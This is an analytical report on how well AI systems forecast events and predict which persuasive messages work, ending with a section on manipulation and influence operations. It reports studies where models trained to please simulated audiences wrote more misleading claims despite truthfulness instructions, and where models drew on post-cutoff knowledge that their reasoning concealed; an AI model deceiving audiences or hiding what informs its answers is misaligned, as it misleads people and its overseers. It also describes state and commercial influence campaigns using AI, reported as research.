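The best AI systems forecast general questions about as well as very good human forecasters. Most of these systems are specialised and combine several models with a search tool. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them.

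### Copying a visible price

Many of these forecasters can see a market price, and matching it takes no independent skill. Suppose a market correctly prices a certain kind of event at 80%. A system that copies the price has an average Brier score of 0.16, while a forecaster who independently estimates 70% averages 0.17. The copier ranks higher, but it cannot forecast where there is no market, and few markets exist on how the public will react to a particular remark or advertisement.

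ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much this helps, using an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The Institute's own baseline models, which lack the outside entries' tools, scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and their adjustments to it lowered their score.

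Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The benchmark scores entries against the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is more accurate than the older price in the prompt by about 0.008 Brier points. An entry that copied the older price exactly would therefore tend to count as worse than the market. But this tougher standard is reasonable for systems with web access, because they could look up the newer price.

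Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, scoring 0.022 and 0.017 points better than the price, respectively. Dominus argues that both should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand, and both pass that test. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Institute singled out its system for topping the ranking on largely the same questions. The system's score on questions asked since July would be better evidence.

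Changes in the published index can also mislead. The index is 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average market error)). The average market error rose from about 0.056 in April to 0.077 in August 2026 as the question pool became harder, which lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6 although their forecasts had not changed. The best AI entry scored 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, and 76.6 in August. Reversing the formula shows that this small rise reflects a large improvement relative to the market, from roughly 0.002 points worse to 0.022 better.

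### Four models and a bookmaker

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models on the tournament's 104 matches. About 24 hours before each match, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet of up to $100. None of the models could have seen the results in training.

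The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so a forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened. Lower is better for both.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | −18.1% |
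| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.803 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | +3.7% |

No model beat the market's Brier score, but Claude and Grok effectively tied it and did slightly better than the market on log loss. The market was also at a small disadvantage because Ding and colleagues used bookmakers' opening odds for the 32 knockout matches, so the models may have had fresher team news.

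The models added little to the odds. Their probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, and all four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast. Gemini mentioned them in only 12%, so it may have reached similar probabilities from the football alone or used odds without mentioning them. Gemini also had the worst Brier score.

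Grok's profit isn't good evidence of skill either. Favourites did better than their odds implied, so betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have returned 10%. Grok bet against the favourite only five times, while Claude did so in 58% of its bets and lost money.

### Results by subject

The Institute's report on parity gives separate results for dataset questions and market questions, but not for politics or culture. Two smaller studies split their results by subject.

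Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without prices, news or search. On the later half of the questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability every time would have produced a worse score of 0.216. So the models did extract some information from the questions, but the study didn't compare them with the market. The later half began on 30 June 2025, before the listed training cutoffs of three of the Claude models, so their training data may have included some of the answers.

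The Claude models scored between 0.165 and 0.219 on politics, between 0.036 and 0.160 on entertainment, and between 0.195 and 0.208 on sport. The lower entertainment scores may not mean that culture is easier to forecast, because there were at most 14 entertainment questions. If nine in ten of those resolved "no", answering 10% every time would score 0.09. Scores also varied widely on subjects with few questions. Two versions of Claude Opus scored 0.102 and 0.229 on the same 34 geopolitics questions.

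*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models from 2025 or earlier on six subjects, with 25 questions on each. The models got 64% to 72% of the politics questions right and 52% to 68% of the entertainment questions. When up to ten news snippets were added to each question, the range for politics stayed the same, but three of the four models got worse on entertainment. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% there, a difference of seven questions. Karkar and Chopra found that the models gave too much weight to recent headlines and rumours, a problem similar to the one simulated voters had with news briefings.

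Their Brier scores are less trustworthy. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but has a Brier score of 0.40. The worst possible score for a forecaster on the right side of 50% that often is 0.34. The likely cause is that models sometimes gave their confidence in their answer and sometimes the chance of "yes", and the scoring treated both as the chance of "yes".

Results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how a minister's approval will change if she apologises. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters.

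Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show the effect of an action. If ministers apologise mainly when a scandal is already serious, approval will tend to fall after apologies, even when the apologies helped. The Institute is studying the difference between conditional forecasts and effects with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

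### Markets on words, approval and votes

On Kalshi's "mention markets", a contract pays out if a particular word occurs in a company's earnings call, in which executives discuss results with investors. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 856 of these contracts, a week before each call.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the question alone | 0.264 |
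| With news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
| With news, transcript and market price | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and adjust it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| Blend of 70% market price and 30% adjusted forecast | 0.139 |

Without any background, GPT-5.1 did worse than answering 50% every time. The previous transcript helped more than the news, which suggests that much of the model's skill came from knowing that companies repeat themselves.

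The blend is the most useful test of whether the model's forecasts add information to the market price. If the price is 45% and the model's adjusted forecast is 80%, the blend is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 80, or 55.5%. A forecaster less accurate than the market can still improve on it this way, provided the two make different mistakes. Blending in GPT-5.1's forecasts improved on the market by only 0.001 points. The share of contracts on the right side of 50% rose from 79.8% to 80.3%, a gain of about four contracts. When the model's adjusted forecast and the price fell on opposite sides of 50%, the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of 70 cases.

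These contracts depend on what executives choose to talk about, so they are only loosely related to public attention. None of the tests described here scores models separately on contracts about approval ratings, search rankings or streaming charts, which depend directly on opinion or attention. Such contracts would make a good test because the outcome is a published number and the price already reflects the latest poll or chart, so a model would have to foresee a shift to beat the price.

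A set of contracts on whether approval will exceed 40%, 42% and 44% would also test whether a model's forecasts are consistent, which they often aren't. For example, a system may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than of winning by at least 1%, which is impossible (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026). Yuan, Alur and colleagues trained a second model to compare GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions, along with its reasoning, and reconcile them. This lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, so some of GPT-5.1's errors came from failing to use information already in its own forecasts and reasoning.

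For elections, prediction market prices are the obvious benchmark for models. Markets gave Democrats a three-in-four chance of winning the Senate in 2026, for a Brier score of about 0.06, but one contract isn't enough to measure the markets' accuracy. A fair comparison would use the market price for every race on the day the models made their forecasts.

### Why past questions can't fill the gap

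Thousands of past polls, elections and controversies could supply the missing tests if models could set aside what they already know. Telling them to use only older knowledge removes, on average, about half the advantage that newer knowledge gives them, but the effect varies widely by subject. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues found that the instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions and only 33% on politics and geopolitics. They suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress.

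One comparison in their study shows how large the distortion can be. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's training cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. That gap of 0.068 is four times the lead superforecasters had over the best models in spring 2026. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. A backtest on questions from before a model's training cutoff could therefore make an ordinary model appear better than superforecasters.

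Reading a model's reasoning won't reveal whether its forecast drew on knowledge of later events. Models trained to reason at length were told not to mention such events, and 98.8% of their written reasoning passed a check for this. Yet their forecasts benefited more than other models' did from knowledge they were supposed to ignore.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) offer a way to detect such leaks without waiting for new events. They gave models a few economic statistics, told them to use no other knowledge from after an early cutoff date, and asked for a forecast a year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same statistics and cutoff, but set the supposed current date well after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would give the same range of forecasts both times. If the forecasts differ, the real date has led the model to use what it learned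 in training about later events.

A second version moves the cutoff up to the original forecast date, so that the model can use all the information available at the time. This can reveal a subtler bias. A model's training data contains a great deal about the background to past events, including policies, speeches and public moods, but much less about the background to events after its release. A backtest can therefore overstate future accuracy even if the model has not memorized the outcome. None of the models that Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed either version.

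Their forecasts covered interest rates, inflation and growth, but the method would also work for public opinion. A researcher could give a model three months of a president's approval ratings, dated 2021, and ask it to predict the fourth month, then repeat the request with the same ratings dated 2033. Both years follow a presidential election, so the political calendar should not change the answer. If the model predicts a sharp fall only for 2021, it is probably remembering that year.

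## Predicting which message will change minds

Unpublished experiments offer another way to test a model on results it can't have been trained on, and there are many of them because social scientists often take months or years to publish. Experiments on messages also measure treatment effects, which are what a persuader most wants to know. Synthetic respondents may predict these effects better than they predict poll results, because an error that is the same with and without the message cancels out.

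### GPT-4 and seventy experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran one large test, first released as a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The latest version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in Nature in July 2026 and covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers who conducted those experiments had all registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked.

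The team gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the message that real participants had seen, and the survey question. GPT-4 estimated how the described person would answer. The team repeated this for many described people and each version of the message, then used the differences between the versions' average estimated answers as the predicted effects.

In the working paper, which had a slightly different set of effects, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues described this accuracy as equal to or better than that of human forecasters. In the Nature version, they make the slightly weaker claim that GPT-4's accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses.

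The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorised results can't explain it. GPT-4's training data presumably included earlier experiments on similar ideas. Learning from those is a legitimate source of skill, but it may help less with kinds of message that nobody has studied. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found high correlations when they used well-known open-weight models. This makes the result easier to check, because researchers can keep using the version they downloaded even if OpenAI changes or withdraws GPT-4.

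Forecast accuracy can differ greatly between model generations. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Forecasts from GPT-4, which dates from 2023, correlated with the real effects at 0.89, versus 0.87 for the average forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5.

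When Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments, it recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. In an interaction, an effect depends on another factor, as when a message persuades young people but not older people. This is a serious weakness for targeting, because choosing different messages for different groups requires predicting interactions.

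*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested models on 276 field experiments, which measure what people do in real settings. The predictions were right 78% of the time, but experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were much harder to predict. Political messages often concern these subjects. The experiments also came from well-known economics publications, so the models' training data may have included some of the results, and accuracy may be lower on new experiments.

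### Unlike experiments and similar drafts

A correlation of 0.85 across 70 experiments doesn't mean GPT-4 can rank twenty drafts of the same advertisement. Some experiments have large effects and others almost none, often for reasons that are easy to guess. For example, telling people a surprising fact and then asking about it will usually change many answers, while a paragraph about abortion will change few votes.

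Suppose the average effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the effects of messages within each experiment vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. A forecaster who knows each experiment's average, but not which of its messages work better, predicts the same effect for all of them. Across all the experiments, these predictions correlate with the actual effects at 5 / √(5² + 3²), or 0.86, even though the forecaster can only guess at random which message in an experiment will work best.

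The closest evidence on whether GPT-4 can predict which message will work best comes from 15 megastudies, large trials that each compare many treatments for the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the 606 effects measured in these trials, though they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Treatments in such trials can have very similar effects, which leaves a forecaster little difference to detect. In one trial, 22 messages promoting flu vaccination had effects between 1 and 3 percentage points.

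Measurement error also lowers these correlations. If true effects have a standard deviation of half a point and each measurement has a standard error of one point, even perfect predictions would correlate with the measured effects at only 0.45. The model may therefore be better at ranking similar messages than the megastudies suggest.

Lippert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89, so a high correlation within one study is possible. But their study covered several topics, so its effects probably varied more than those of drafts written by one campaign for one candidate.

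### Effects twice too large

GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary on the Nature study. This is consistent with the high correlation, because doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged.

Simulations probably overestimate a message's effect partly because simulated participants take account of the whole message, while many real participants skim it or think about something else. If a message moves attentive readers by 6 points but only half of the participants are attentive, the real effect is 3 points. If the attentive share is the same for every message, each prediction is twice the real effect, but the messages are still ranked correctly. Simulated people are also too much alike, so a message that changes one persona's answer may change the answers of all similar personas.

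Exaggerated predictions matter little when choosing between two leaflets, but they do matter when deciding whether to print any, because if the real effect is half the predicted one, each extra supporter costs twice as much. Halving every prediction would help if the error were the same everywhere, but a campaign would need real experiments from similar campaigns to check that.

### The value of choosing the best draft

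A simple calculation shows how much a persuader gains from imperfect predictions. Suppose a campaign has *n* drafts whose true effects have a standard deviation, or spread, of *s*. Suppose also that the predicted and true effects are jointly normal with correlation *r* (roughly, both follow bell curves and rise together along a straight line).

If a draft's prediction is *z* standard deviations above the average prediction, its true effect is on average *r* × *s* × *z* above the average draft's. With *r* = 1 the whole predicted advantage is real, and with *r* = 0 none of it is. The campaign picks the draft with the highest prediction. For that draft, *z* is on average the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, so

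expected gain over an average draft = *r* × *s* × expected maximum of *n* draws

The table gives the gain in points when the spread is 1 point.

| Drafts | Expected maximum | Gain if *r* = 0.3 | Gain if *r* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.76 |

A forecaster with *r* = 0.3 explains only 9% of the variation between drafts, but achieves 30% of the gain that perfect foresight would. Extra drafts are a poor substitute for accuracy, since choosing from a thousand drafts with *r* = 0.3 gains slightly less than choosing from five with *r* = 0.85. The benefit of a thousand drafts may be smaller still, because a language model that writes them will repeat itself, and near-copies have nearly equal effects.

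The relevant *r* is the correlation among the campaign's own drafts, not the 0.85 across unlike experiments. The 0.3 only illustrates weaker skill, since neither study reports a figure for drafts from a single campaign.

The chosen draft will also tend to do worse than predicted, since it ranked first partly because the model overrated it. If predictions and true effects both have a spread of 1 point, the top-ranked of twenty drafts should have a predicted lead of 1.87 points over the average, but with *r* = 0.3 its expected actual lead is only 0.56 points.

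Combining forecasts raises *r*, the correlation between predicted and true effects. According to Bickley, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts together were more accurate than either alone. Suppose a model and a panel of people each correlate with the true effects at 0.3, and with each other at 0.3. Their average then correlates with the true effects at 0.37, and the expected gain from choosing among twenty drafts rises from 0.56 to 0.69 points.

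Predicting which message will change minds doesn't require a model to write messages or argue with anyone, which are separate abilities. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social-media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing collection.

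### What campaigns already gain from testing

American campaigns can test advertisements on real people to see which ones work. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements from 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. Luke Hewitt also worked on the GPT-4 study.

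The company Swayable ran the tests online. It randomly assigned each person to watch either one of the advertisements or an unrelated public-service video, such as one about texting while driving. Afterwards, people rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Four of the eight researchers declared a financial interest in Swayable, but the analysis included every eligible test, so neither the company nor its clients could leave out the failures.

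Some of the variation in measured effects is due to chance, because each advertisement had only a few hundred viewers. Hewitt and colleagues therefore removed this noise to estimate how much the true effects varied. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formula above to their estimates.

| Elections | Average effect | Spread of true effects | Gain from best-predicted of 20, *r* = 0.3 | Gain, *r* = 0.85 |
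|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 2.25 |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

The absolute gains are small, particularly for presidential advertisements, where voters had least to learn. But with *r* = 0.3, the chosen presidential advertisement would still be 22% more effective than an average one. Averaged across the three groups, the spread in effects was about half the average effect.

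Hewitt and colleagues also tried to predict the advertisements' effects from their features. Research assistants recorded the tone, the messenger, the emotions each video appealed to, and whether it gave new facts, among other features. Only one of 39 comparisons across the three groups of elections gave a consistent and statistically significant result. "Pushier" advertisements in 2020 did more to improve opinions of the candidate, but were no better at winning votes. This result is hard to use because the assistants rarely agreed on which videos were pushy.

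In some elections, the features together did explain part of the variation in effects on votes. The share was at most 39%, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, and it was zero in the presidential race. A share of 39% corresponds to an *r* of about 0.62. But the researchers could find these patterns only after they had the test results, and the patterns changed from one election to the next.

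A language model might do better, since it can judge a whole script instead of a list of features. But what persuades people changes with the news, the opponent and whatever else voters have recently seen, so a model that has learned what worked in 2018 may be wrong about 2020.

To estimate what testing is worth, Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign. They assumed that untested advertising wins one vote per $200, that an extra advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that each test participant costs $2.50. The best strategy was to spend about 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing alternatives. In the simulation, after subtracting the cost of the tests, this strategy added 1,581 votes (32%) to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would have won without testing, and 15,197 votes (61%) to the 25,000 for a campaign with $5 million.

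Richer campaigns gain more from testing advertisements because they can afford more tests and can show the winning advertisement to more people. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections.

Campaigns seem to agree about its value. Swayable tested advertisements in 20% of the toss-up House races in 2018 and 56% in 2022. Semafor's *New study shoots down popular Democratic theories* reports that the House Democrats' campaign committee hired the firm in 2020 and 2022 and chose it to lead message testing for 2024. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable says it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

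### Predictions compared with tests

A rough comparison suggests that even weak predictions could be worth about as much as a modest testing programme. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulation, the spread of the ads' effects is 51% of the average effect. With that spread, choosing the script with the highest predicted effect out of twenty would make the advertising 29% more effective if the predictions had *r* = 0.3. The $1 million campaign gained a similar 32% from testing, but with predictions it would have to film only one script, and the predictions would cost almost nothing. For the $5 million campaign, testing is about twice as valuable as these predictions. A model with *r* = 0.85 would raise effectiveness by 81%, more than testing does for either campaign.

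Cheap predictions would reduce one advantage of rich campaigns, since a candidate for a city council could afford them too. Stanford already hosts a free demonstration, the *Experimental Results Forecaster*, which predicts treatment effects on American adults. It runs on GPT-4o-mini to save money, so the published results for GPT-4 don't show how accurate the demonstration is. Rich campaigns would still gain more votes from a better advertisement, because they can show it to more people.

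Predictions can also be expressed as the number of people a campaign would have to test to rank its drafts equally well. A test's results correlate with the true effects at

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *v*² / *k*)

where *k* is the number of people who see each draft and *v* is the standard deviation of their answers after adjusting for party, age and similar facts. Suppose *v* is 20 points. With a spread of 1 point, a model with *r* = 0.3 is worth a test on 40 people per draft, or $100 at Swayable's prices. A model with *r* = 0.85 is worth a test on about 1,040, or $2,600.

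A test needs far more people when the drafts are more alike. With the presidential spread of 0.34 points, matching *r* = 0.3 takes about 340 people per draft, and matching *r* = 0.85 takes about 9,000. The presidential tests in the archive had around 700 people per advertisement, which on the same assumption gives an *r* of only about 0.4. When the differences between messages are small, real tests are a weaker alternative to a model than they first appear, though a model would probably also be worse at telling such messages apart.

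The accuracy of a test with real people is known in advance and improves with more participants. A test also measures how people react now, including to events after a model's training. A sensible campaign would use both, with a model cutting a hundred scripts to five and real people choosing among them.

Both methods are limited to the answers people give immediately after watching. Advertising has far smaller effects outside surveys. Hewitt and colleagues put them at about 100 times smaller, so an advertisement that persuades 1.5 people in 100 in a survey would persuade about 1.5 in 10,000 outside one. Their simulation assumes that all effects shrink in the same proportion. Nobody seems to have tested this assumption on a large number of advertisements, and it would be wrong if the effects of some messages wear off faster than others. In that case, even a model that predicted survey effects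 perfectly could recommend the wrong advertisement.

Another way to combine predictions with real participants keeps the model's errors from biasing the result. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider simulated participants too unreliable to replace people, but use the predictions to make experiments on people more precise. In a simple version, the model predicts each participant's answer before the researcher randomly assigns who sees the message. The researcher then compares the gap between real and predicted answers in the two groups. Random assignment makes the prediction errors equal in both groups on average, so the estimated effect is unbiased even if the predictions are bad.

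How much precision this adds depends on the correlation between predicted and real individual answers. With the best weighting, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation. At 0.20, the average for digital twins built from more than 500 answers, it falls by 4%, which is like recruiting 4% more people. At 0.8 it would fall by 64%. But the opinions that models predict that well are mostly ones that follow from party, and Swayable's 2020 tests already adjusted for party where possible.

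### Synthetic focus groups

Campaigns also use focus groups, in which a moderator leads a handful of voters through a discussion. The aim is to learn how people talk about an issue, what they misunderstand and which objections the campaign hadn't considered. A focus group can't measure a treatment effect, because it is small and has no comparison group.

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) examines when political parties can replace real voters with simulated ones, which take a fraction of the time and money. Claudio Novelli says in Tech Policy Press' *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* that the team soon realised the answer "was not a binary".

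*Fake Plastic Voters* offers party strategists a decision matrix to help them choose a type of simulation and decide when they need real participants alongside or instead of simulated ones. Its three dimensions are strategic purpose (what the party wants to learn), the risk of acting on the answer, and how well real evidence supports the simulation.

A party that wants a list of possible objections to a housing policy risks little by asking simulated voters, since its staff can judge each objection for themselves. Relying on simulated voters to decide whether to abandon the policy is much riskier, because the party would also need to know how many voters hold each objection, and synthetic polls have often been far off on such figures. Asking real people is even more important when the policy concerns a group that models represent poorly or an event that happened last week.

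When simulated voters talk to one another, the whole group may also drift towards the opinion built into the language model, as agents did in discussions of gun control. The transcript can look just like persuasion, but it doesn't teach a moderator what they would learn from seeing one participant change another's mind in a real focus group. A party could check for drift by running the same group with several models, and by asking each simulated voter the same questions without any discussion.

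## From forecasting to manipulation

A campaign that picks the better of two honest leaflets hasn't manipulated anyone, even if a language model made the choice. Forecasting raises the risk of manipulation when it helps someone find the falsehood that people will believe, or the moment when they are least likely to check it. The argument that it does so has four premises:

1. The model predicts how people will respond to a message, not just where opinion is heading anyway.
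2. It does this better or more cheaply than polls, trials and experienced staff.
3. Whoever uses it can get the chosen message in front of enough people.
4. The effect lasts long enough to change something that matters, such as a vote.

All four conditions have to hold. Someone who predicts reactions perfectly gains nothing if they can't reach anyone or if their audience forgets the message before election day.

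GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments support the first two premises, at least for the answers people give right after seeing a message. But they don't show that anyone can use such forecasts to influence a real public.

### Training on a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens when a model learns to please an audience simulated by another model. El and Zou gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news articles.

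For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to forecast the personas' comments.

El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on new products, candidates and articles. The table gives the results for the second version. A trained model no better than the untrained one would win 50% of contests. GPT-4o classified messages as misleading or not, and human evaluators checked its accuracy.

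| Task and model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

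The study's headline figures make these changes sound larger. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen, and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in every thousand. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the gain from one training run with the rise in deception from another. The run with the 6.3-point gain in sales had 5.7% more misrepresentation, not 14%.

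It seems more likely that the trained models won because training rewarded confident, specific claims, some of which happened to be false, than because they were deceptive. Only 2.6% of the trained Llama's sales pitches were misleading, barely more than before training, yet it won about 56% of contests. Qwen's pitches became more misleading without winning noticeably more often, and Llama's social-media posts won more often while becoming more accurate. The personas saw only the messages, so they couldn't check claims against the product description, and the model faced no penalty for false ones.

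The audience was simulated, so the models may have learned what appeals to GPT-4o-mini rather than to people. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches. Real people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, nearly the same as the 55.9% among simulated customers. This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can carry over to real ones. But these people only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and the researchers didn't repeat the check for campaign statements or news posts, where simulated audiences are less reliable.

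The experiment suggests that deception can also arise without a manipulator. A company that uses a simulated audience to improve its advertisements may publish more false claims even if nobody asked for them.

### What the GoLaxy documents show

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that monitors public opinion for the Chinese government and businesses, seems to have tried to deliver messages to a public, which nobody in that experiment had to do. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link in April 2025 to 399 pages of what appeared to be the company's internal documents. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that a disgruntled employee seems to have leaked them. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they mainly reflect what the company was doing before today's models existed.

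The documents give the most detail on monitoring and profiling. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. GoLaxy's database held profiles of 170 Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records. One weekly report, from shortly before Taiwan's January 2024 election, covered 634,448 pieces of online content and tracked jumps in individual candidates' media exposure. Another project was meant to sort people in the news into hardline, friendly, swing and neutral figures.

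This measures attention and opinion but doesn't predict them. The documents come closest to forecasting reactions in a plan to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences, and to create at least 100 virtual personas that could interact with people in ten scripted scenarios. The plan shows that GoLaxy wanted to model its audience before today's chatbots made this easy, but The Online Citizen gives no results that show the company was able to.

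GoLaxy's claims about influence are also hard to confirm. In the documents, the company says its "Smart Propaganda System" can target people in real time and write high-quality content, and that it has already had "certain political effects". The Times could not tell whether the company had used the system to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. In December 2023 GoLaxy recommended messages that would exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion, but the party that Beijing opposed won the presidency again, and experts disagree about whether the effort made any difference. During the pandemic the company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, but public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon the policy.

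Delivery was a problem too. The documents describe hundreds of automated accounts but acknowledge that creating convincing ones in large numbers remained a bottleneck. Doublethink Lab identified only four accounts that it was confident GoLaxy ran.

GoLaxy told the Times that it had not built a bot network, done psychological profiling, or done any work related to Hong Kong or other elections. It called the newspaper's information "misinformation" and said it was independent of the government. After the Times contacted it, however, GoLaxy removed references to its national security work from its website. The site had also named the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences as the company's founder. When Axios published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the documents were not yet public, and Axios could not independently verify them. Goldstein and Benson have since made the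 archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson concluded in a guest essay for the Times that AI-driven propaganda is already "operational, sophisticated". Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, is more cautious. She describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that sells opinion monitoring, and finds that fully automatic systems still seem to be mostly in testing, while human operators run most of the systems in use. Her reading fits the documents better, because they are strong evidence of intent and data collection but weak evidence that GoLaxy could predict which message would work or that its messages changed many minds.

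Forecasts can also do harm without persuading anyone. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines a second leak, from Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. The company's researchers explored using language models to combine data on people's movements, browsing and contacts, and to predict what people it considered "harmful" would do next. Benson and Goldstein say the predictions may be less accurate than the designers hope. But a state that acts on bad predictions can still punish harmless people and frighten others, because this kind of control doesn't depend on how anyone responds to a message.

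### Influence operations in 2026

More recent cases involve better models. *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds* (Koh, 2026) describes an Istanbul company that sold political influence. Its operators gave Claude real census and electoral data and used it to profile Malaysian constituencies, so that they could target voters by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. They also used Claude to coordinate more than 1,000 accounts on X. Anthropic found no sign that the operation gained significant traction.

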